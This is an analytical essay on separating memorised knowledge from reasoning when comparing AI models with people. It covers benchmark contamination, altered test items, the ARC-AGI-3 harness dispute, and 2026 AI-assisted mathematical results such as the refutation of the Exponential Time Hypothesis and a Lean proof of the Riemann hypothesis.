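Lewis and Mitchell's paper contains real figures for the calculation, from a second kind of puzzle that Webb and colleagues invented, the digit matrix. This is a three-by-three grid that follows a rule, with one cell left blank for the solver to fill in. In the original version, the blank is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another. They gave the puzzles to 301 people, each of whom saw only one version.

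| Version of the digit matrix | GPT-4 | People | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.0 | 71.5 | 9.5 |
| Blank in a random cell | 47.7 | 77.1 | −29.4 |
| Symbols in place of digits | 79.2 | 70.4 | 8.8 |

The estimate is 38.9 points for the moved blank and 0.7 for the symbols (the symbol variant left out one type of rule, because symbols have no order). GPT-4 is unlikely to have reached its 81% by recalling stored answers, because the puzzle type was new and a program had generated the items. The 38.9 points therefore should not be read as the share of original puzzles whose answers it had recalled. The layout probably mattered more, since a blank at the very end suits a model trained to predict what comes next. The formula measures how much more an alteration lowers the AI's score than people's scores, and the researcher has to find the reason some other way.

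Comparison with human scores can also make a model's drop look smaller. In a third experiment, GPT-4 and people picked which of two stories had the same plot structure as a given story. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded the correct story so that it no longer resembled the given story sentence by sentence, GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Subtracting the human drop of 8 points from GPT-4's drop of 14 leaves 6 points, which could be chance with only 18 stories.

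### "None of the other answers"

Researchers can also keep the question and change the answer options. Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test of medical knowledge, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", as reported in The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. This removes the diagnosis that a model may have merely linked with certain symptoms, but a model that can think through the case should still be able to rule out the other options. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi explained that her team ran the study because models had struggled with clinical decision support in its earlier tests, and the team suspected that pattern matching wasn't enough for such tasks.

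PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists the six models tested, including two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers asked all six to reason step by step. According to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, altering the questions made the models a lot less accurate, with DeepSeek getting 6 of the final 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Meta's Llama 26. If these are counts of all wrong answers, the drops in accuracy may be smaller, because each model may have missed some of the same questions in their original form.

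A drop on this test shows that a model had relied on seeing the right answer among the options. That reliance could come from recall, but a solver who reasons also gets help from the list. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, the solver only has to judge that one option is better than the others, but to choose "none", the solver has to be confident that all the other options are wrong. Doctors might well lose points here too, and researchers can't subtract the doctors' drop from the model's unless doctors take both versions.

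A clinician reviewed all 100 altered questions and found only 68 in which "none" was the one correct answer, so the other 32 were discarded. When the best treatment is removed from a list, the second-best may become a defensible choice. Unpublished clinical cases avoid this problem because they don't need to be altered.

### Sorting questions by date

Researchers can also leave the questions unchanged and sort them by date. A higher score on questions from before a model's training cut-off suggests that the model saw them in training. But Cheng and colleagues found that published cut-offs can be misleading. Later questions may also be harder or depend on facts that the model never received. A sudden drop at the cut-off is therefore better evidence of exposure than a slow decline over several years.

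Keeping the questions fixed and comparing models from before and after their publication is often cleaner than altering the questions. Webb and colleagues did this with the shuffled-alphabet problems, which came out in 2023. They tested two versions of GPT-4 that could not run code, one with a training cut-off in April 2023, before the problems were published, and one with a cut-off that December. The two did about equally badly. The version that could run code did about as well on a brand-new alphabet as on the shuffled one, so leaked answers are a poor explanation for its success.

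### Newer reasoning models

Nearly all the drops described so far come from models released before 2025, many of which had to answer without working through intermediate steps. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested current models on problems using Webb and colleagues' scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 scored 99.2% on the standard problems and 97.3% on those that skip a letter. People in Webb and colleagues' study scored 51.5% on the letter-skipping problems.

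Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet, so they couldn't measure the drop from it. But since no score can exceed 100%, GPT-5.4 could have lost at most 0.8 points on the standard problems and 2.7 on the harder ones. In that respect, the weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found has nearly disappeared in this model, but not in every model. Kimi-K3 scored 90.5% and 85.3% on the two sets, and GLM-5.3 scored only 58.7% and 29.5%, well below the human figure for the harder set. GPT-5.4 also did worse with less reasoning, scoring 89.3% on the standard problems at its lowest reasoning setting.

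This result, together with the leading models' small drops on GSM1k and DeepSeek-R1's few errors on the altered medical questions, suggests that the effect has shrunk a great deal for the strongest models on short, well-defined problems. It is weaker evidence about reasoning on unfamiliar material, because the scrambled alphabet has been online since 2023 and current models may have trained on it.

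A model can keep the same score on really new questions by recalling a method. If it has trained on thousands of worked problems about discounts, it can store the method (multiply by the fraction that remains, then add the delivery charge) and apply it to any names and numbers. Combining the stored method with the figures in the question counts as reasoning in the sense used here, but the model didn't have to find the method. Melanie Mitchell, in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* (2024), distinguishes this reliance on similar training items from contamination. Changing the numbers can expose stored answers, but not stored methods. People learn methods at school too, so this reliance isn't unique to machines, but it limits what an unchanged score can show about problems for which no method is known. Puzzles such as ARC-AGI are designed to avoid this limitation by requiring a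 new rule for every task.

### SWE-bench Verified

Exposure helped make SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of AI in programming, obsolete. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report from one of 12 public Python projects and the code as it stood before the repair. The model has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks for faults. In February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. It gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

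One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks. Many of the hidden tests checked for details that weren't in the bug report. One task's tests required a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. If those 82 tasks are practically impossible for an honest solver, the highest honest score is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

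The other reason was contamination, and the flaws made it worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which are worth 6 points on the test. One of them required a setting named edit_only, which the report hadn't clearly asked for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework, had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. An excellent programmer who had never read Django's release notes would probably have failed, because skill is of little use when a question leaves out something essential, and the best way to pass is to remember the missing detail.

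OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or task descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions during these conversations, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. Reciting a repair on request doesn't prove that a model relied on it while solving the task, but OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen in training.

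A programmer taking this test would not have that memory, so a comparison of the two scores would mix skill with prior exposure in unknown proportions. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorization and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory. The part of SWE-bench Pro on which OpenAI reports results is also public, so later models may train on those tasks too.

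## Tests that control what each side knows beforehand

Altered questions can't rule out the use of stored methods, so some researchers try to control what people and models know before the test begins. They set tasks on which stored knowledge helps little, let people look up anything, or give both the same file of evidence.

### Puzzles that are hard to study for

The idea of making stored knowledge useless owes most to the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with built-in rules or more training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill. In a much simplified form, the measure for one task is:

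difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is roughly how much the task differs from what the system has already encountered. If two learners reach the same skill, the one who knew less at the start and practised less gets the higher score. Chollet defined these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate for a person or a large model, so a practical test has to keep prior knowledge and experience roughly equal instead.

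His own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in March 2025.

Even on these puzzles, models can draw on what they remember from training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt hadn't mentioned it or named the test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, concludes that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. Developers can also use a model to generate millions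 of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them, until few of the hidden puzzles are really unfamiliar.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the keys do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games and kept the other 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different from the published ones.

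The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the level is worth (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking between moves doesn't affect the score, so it reflects how much experience of the game a player needed.

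ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a controlled study of 458 people. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by how many actions they took and used the upper median as the baseline (the third-best of five, for example).

The post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between "100%" for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The complaint has some merit, because people who gave up don't affect the baseline, and "humans can solve 100%" only means that at least two people in ten finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average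 human tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% therefore represents a good player, not a typical one. That made little difference at launch, when the best model scored 0.5%, but it would matter a great deal for a model that scored 50%.

### One model, two scores

Scores on the hidden games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The table combines figures from ARC Prize with two that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

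| Model and month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% | 97.7% (probably) |

The last figure is marked "probably" because ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't state which harness produced it.

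Under the standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses each developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize long histories. ARC Prize reports the two conditions separately.

The dispute over harnesses began with GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standard approach without provider-specific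 settings to keep comparisons fair.

Memory made an even larger difference for the next model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% under the standard harness at maximum effort. Both setups used the same weights, so the 37-point gap between the model's best scores under the two setups can't be due to a difference between models.

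The high score required both a stronger model and a harness that let it keep its work. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar memory features in OpenAI's experiment and still scored only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the hidden ones. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role. The ranking of models also seems to depend on the harness, since Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra under the standard one and trails it slightly in the other column.

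The adapter is arguably the fairer condition for a comparison with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. But the testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in another harness, where it wrote and ran its own programs, as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Other harnesses contain strategies that people wrote. A Duke University team built one such harness knowing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game, up from 0%, but still scored 0% on another. Such a strategy is a privileged input if it includes what its writers learned from playing the games, whereas a record of the model's own earlier reasoning is not.

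Through the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a model can learn small, unfamiliar games from very little experience *during* the test. Its experience before the test is unknown, because outsiders can't inspect the training data. A developer could have trained it on thousands of home-made games in the same style, though the foundation tries to exclude systems prepared in this way. The test therefore measures only part of what Chollet calls experience, the part gained during the test itself.

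Practice on the older puzzles doesn't seem to be enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### What people bring to a new game

People also bring prior knowledge to an unfamiliar game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders, monsters, a key and a door. They then made versions with the same rules but different graphics. Some replaced the objects with plain blocks of colour, while others used misleading pictures or made the objects hard to tell from the background. The average time to finish rose from about two minutes in the original to more than 20 in the most heavily disguised version.

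The players of the disguised game presumably reasoned as well as the others, but they couldn't use their knowledge that a ladder is for climbing and that a key probably opens something. A program that learned by trial and error needed millions of actions for this kind of game, but disguising the objects hardly slowed it, because it had no prior information about what a ladder was. So when people learn a new game much faster than a program, some of their advantage comes from recalling what they already know.

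ARC-AGI-3 leaves out familiar objects such as ladders and keys, but it can't remove people's general knowledge of games. Most adults will guess that the arrow keys move something and that a level ends when they reach a goal. The study by Dubey and colleagues also suggests how to measure the effect of this knowledge. Researchers could disguise the ARC-AGI-3 games further, test new players, and see how many more actions they need.

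### People with the whole web

Researchers can also give people as much access to knowledge as possible. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this in *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts, who had similar training in other fields, could use anything on the web except language models and spent over half an hour per question on average. They scored 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4 scored 39%.

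The non-experts' result shows that access to information can help very little on its own. Much of what they needed was presumably online, but someone who doesn't know the field may not know what to search for or may not recognise the answer on the page. Their score is also low partly because Rein and colleagues paid question writers extra for questions that experts got right and non-experts got wrong.

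Models soon passed both groups. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions chosen by a stricter version of the same principle. The model's lead over the non-experts can't come from better web access during the test, but it could come from information the model stored in training, perhaps including the questions themselves, which had been public for two years.

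Testing the same model with and without tools shows how much outside help raises an AI's score. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 questions at the edge of academic knowledge. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 8-point gain came from the tools. Some of the gain may have come from calculation rather than information, and a search can also find a published answer to the exam question itself. To separate these effects, Google would have had to test search and code individually and block pages that discuss the exam.

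No model reached 10% in the exam's original paper, from January 2025, but *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The early scores were artificially low because the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, and few of them could expect to do well outside their own subject, so a model's total score across all subjects has no obvious human counterpart.

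### The same evidence for both sides

A matched-input comparison gives people and models the same material. For *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) invented 24 criminal, medical and financial case files, each between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Nobody can recall the facts of an invented case, but some answers might still be guessable. The team therefore first asked three models all 1,604 questions without showing them the files, and dropped the 190 that at least two models answered correctly.

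The questions test whether solvers can work out what follows from the evidence. In one murder case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug, and the solver has to say which conclusion no longer holds. The solver should reject the fingerprint match but keep the finding of cyanide, because it rests on a separate chemical test.

For the human comparison, the team chose 60 questions and made a packet of evidence for each. The packets averaged about 12 entries and mixed the necessary evidence with material that might mislead. Three undergraduate engineering students answered each question independently, and the team scored their majority answer. Two models received the same packets.

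| | Correct answers out of 60 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 38 | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28 | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 41.7% |

People beat the better model by 10 questions, or nearly 17 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no real lead to one of 34 points. The majority vote also gave people an advantage. If the three made independent mistakes and the questions were equally hard, one person would have scored about 59%. Both models were also well behind the leading ones by late 2026. The result is weak evidence of how people compare with current AI, but the design is worth repeating with more questions and newer models.

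With the packets, neither side had to search for evidence, which is a large part of the task. The two models averaged 17.8% on the main set of 1,414 questions when they had to read whole case files, and 38.4% when they had only the relevant passages. When Moharir and colleagues gave them the same relevant evidence as structured data instead of prose, with labelled fields for times, people and events, the average rose to 58.9%.

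So a change of format raised the models' accuracy by about as much as removing all the irrelevant text. This makes it harder to define "the same input", since people would probably rather read the prose. Researchers following Firestone's advice to adapt the task to each side would give the models structured data and the people a narrative. Both sides would then have the same facts, but the researchers would have to show that neither format included some of the reasoning as well.

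### Rating what each question demands

Researchers can also rate how much knowledge and reasoning each question requires, without changing the inputs. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed the ADeLe scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. Some cover knowledge of particular areas, such as the natural or social sciences, while others cover logical reasoning, attention and similar abilities. Naming an obscure enzyme would rate high on knowledge and low on reasoning, while solving a long seating puzzle would rate low on knowledge and high on reasoning.

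The team wrote a rubric for each scale and had GPT-4o use the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model and scale, they then looked at how the success rate falls as the demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. The ratings can also show that a benchmark measures more than the skill it was meant to test. One benchmark of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also required specialised knowledge.

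If the ratings capture something real, they should predict results on new questions. The team trained a program to predict from the ratings alone whether a given model would answer a question correctly, then tested it on tasks and whole benchmarks it had not been trained on. It generally did better than programs that used the text of the question, especially on unfamiliar material. In *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* (2025), Microsoft Research, which took part in the project, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

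That figure needs a baseline, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be right 80% of the time. The better performance on unfamiliar tasks is more persuasive. But good predictions don't prove that the ratings cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning, because questions that demand a lot of one often demand a lot of the other. The ratings also describe the question, not how a solver answered it. A model can answer a puzzle rated 5 for reasoning from memory if it has seen the solution.

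### Easy questions that models get wrong

When a model fails a question that needs hardly any specialist knowledge, poor reasoning seems the obvious explanation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

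The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Four people answered one question from each group without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. This figure is somewhat inflated because the team kept only groups in which at least three of the four people succeeded. The team also chose the questions because some earlier model had failed them, but GPT-6.2 Astra still scored 97.8% on a single try.

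Of the 18 tested models' wrong answers, 73% came from misreading the picture, for example by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Another 8% look more like misplaced recall, because the model answered a familiar version of the question instead, such as by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose wording had changed.

Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with symbols. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort, and counted a group of four questions as passed only if the model answered each one correctly four times. Higher effort raised the pass rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. If the model has misread which mugs are steaming, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

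People and models also struggled with different subjects, which an average over all subjects would hide. On the 315 candidate questions they were given, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). The order was reversed for the models on the final questions, where they scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics.

The 73% is approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models, sorted the errors, although Gemini 4 Carbon got 72% when it repeated the sorting. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so many errors would involve them anyway. The largest category also includes mistakes in following a path through an image, which arguably requires some reasoning as well as sight. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also found weak perception. The models' accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, even though their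 overall scores varied much more.

Difficulty with perception may also have lowered the early ARC-AGI-3 scores of AI models. People see the games as coloured pictures, while models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on the test. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, citing the game on which the Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% without changing how the model received the frames. But the harness also let the model run code on its record of past frames, which could have helped it identify what was in them. A cleaner experiment would be to give a model an accurate list of the objects in every frame, with no hint about the rules, and measure how much its score rises.

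## Results on problems nobody had solved

Every test described so far has an answer key that could leak. If a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, it can't have copied the proof from its training data or found it with a search engine, because no proof existed. Unsolved problems therefore rule out recall of a finished answer better than new numbers or an invented case file do.

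Testing a model on unsolved problems controls only for access to an existing solution. The model can still use methods from its training data, which covers more mathematics than anyone could read. Its developer may also use a lot of computing power, or try thousands of problems and announce only the successes. The control fails if someone had already solved the problem without the testers knowing.

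### Old solutions to "open" problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed questions in more than 1,000 papers. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. He and a colleague had been using the model to look for existing solutions that had been forgotten. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

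eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explains that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he personally doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

The searches were still useful. An old paper may settle a question without mentioning Erdős or using his wording, so the searcher has to recognise that two different statements are equivalent. But GPT-5 succeeded by finding published answers, which is no evidence that it could have worked out the proofs itself.

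More careful people made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two amateurs in their early twenties, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Problem 333 on Christmas morning. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled it in 1977. The model may have learned the old argument in training or worked it out independently, and nobody can tell which from the proof alone. In January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro on Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution.

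Retrieval still accounted for much of the early success. That winter, a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 of the problems listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### A counterexample that experts didn't expect

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model produced the first historically important result by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had proposed that if *n* points are placed on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows.

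Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, so anything the model had stored about the likely answer would have favored the wrong one. The disproof used existing tools from algebraic number theory, a well-developed but distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Tim Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". The new connection was also useful to people, who improved on the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

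### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host is choosing which of *n* people to invite, under a long list of conditions such as "invite Ann, or invite Bob, or leave out Carol". Each condition names three people, and at least one of its three parts must hold. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list satisfies every condition. The simplest algorithm checks all 2^*n* possible lists, about a million for 20 people and more than 10^30 for 100. Better algorithms skipped many of the lists, but the work each required still grew by some fixed factor with every extra person.

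The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was the conjecture that, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time, where *n* is the number of variables. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, the new algorithm takes time

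2^(*O*(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*))

where *O* hides a constant. What matters is the fraction that multiplies *n*, which takes the place of *c*. As *n* grows, √log *n* outgrows log log *n*, so the fraction sinks towards zero and eventually drops below any fixed *c* that anyone might propose. It sinks very slowly. With the hidden constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.66 when *n* is 2^100 and 0.13 when *n* is 2^10,000.

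The algorithm is not practical for planning a party. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm just checks every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (people and conditions, in the example). The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. The result concerns what algorithms can do in principle, and it removes an assumption on which other theorems depended.

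Anthropic's model found a refutation independently. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model found the core algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper cites 92 works, on subjects that include tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions), counting problems and the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One of them, from 2024, had already shown that a conjecture about tensors and a conjecture about slow algorithms can't both be true. So people had found part of the bridge between the two subjects. (A reference list records what a finished paper credits, which may differ from what the model used during its search.)

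When Fortnow wrote, two days after OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions of the proof. That suggests specialists already knew most of the ingredients, although in 27 years nobody had put them together.

Fortnow doubts that the same approach will settle P versus NP, the larger question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compares using language models on it to "getting many cavemen working together to get to the moon", because nobody has a good approach for them to build on. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that as recently as 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding its own proofs.

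### Local smoothing

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a second result on the same day, a proof of the 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how strongly waves can focus. A circular ripple travelling inwards starts low and wide, piles up into a tall spike at the centre, and quickly spreads out again. A wave can be extremely concentrated, but only briefly. The conjecture gives an exact limit on the concentration averaged over a stretch of time as well as over space. Mathematicians measure this by raising the height of the wave to a power *p* before averaging, so that a large *p* gives tall peaks more weight.

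Local smoothing is connected to other famous problems because a wave can be cut into small packets, each of which moves in a straight line and sweeps out a thin tube. For a wave to stay focused longer than the conjecture allows, many tubes pointing in different directions would have to overlap heavily. The Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle around in as little room as possible, concerns how tightly such tubes can be packed. Mathematicians settled it in three dimensions only in 2025, but they had shown long before, through a chain of implications, that local smoothing would imply it. The model's proof therefore also settled Kakeya in every dimension.

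OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, was ready the next day. A Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, but somebody has to read the proof to tell which of its ideas are new. OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

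### The Riemann hypothesis

This difficulty is greater for the year's most famous result. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, and released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four separate machine checks, all of which finished without errors.

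Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought it was too early to tell how many new ideas the proof contains. Rubinstein's draft guide to the argument lists the published results that the Lean version uses. It also derives two of the argument's estimates from published theorems, but the central inequality has no such short derivation.

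The human contribution was also larger here than in the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a strong mathematician working with a model, and doesn't show what either would have done alone.

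### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

In mathematics, it is hard to say what information humans and AI each had. A smaller puzzle from October 2026 comes closer to a comparison in which both had the same information. Widely used American standards for encryption and digital signatures depend on curves generated from long "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and never explained them, which led some people to suspect a back door. An employee of the agency recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase. People followed that lead for years and found nothing.

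Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the true origin of the seeds in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

The model had the same public numbers as the human searchers, and it had probably seen the recollection about a joke phrase in training too. It succeeded by testing a different explanation, that the numbers came from a clock. A joke phrase could be almost anything, so a failed search never shows that the recollection is wrong. A clock that counts seconds has only about 31.5 million possible starting points in a year, which a computer can test quickly, and an exact match to a long number can't be a coincidence.

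Computing power is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. A piece of information seems to have held the people back, and, unusually, knowing less might have helped them. The model may have given the recollection less weight or tried more ideas in less time, and knowing which generators programmers used in the 1990s would have helped it guess. One way to find out would be to give the seeds to programmers who had never heard about the joke.

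### Mere recall, and ordinary people

The results of 2026 refute the blunt form of the charge of mere recall, that a language model can only return what somebody has already written. No earlier text contained a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and experts leaned towards the wrong answer on the unit distance problem.

A milder version of the charge is that models recombine known methods. This describes the unit distance result well and probably the 3-SAT algorithm too, but most mathematicians also work this way, and it counts as reasoning in the sense used here. The milder version is better read as a guess that models will stall where no existing tools are within reach. Fortnow's view of P versus NP is one such guess.

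Some people also suspected that AI solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this suspicion was reasonable until November, but that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. Naming the problem beforehand removes one kind of selection, but it doesn't show how often models fail.

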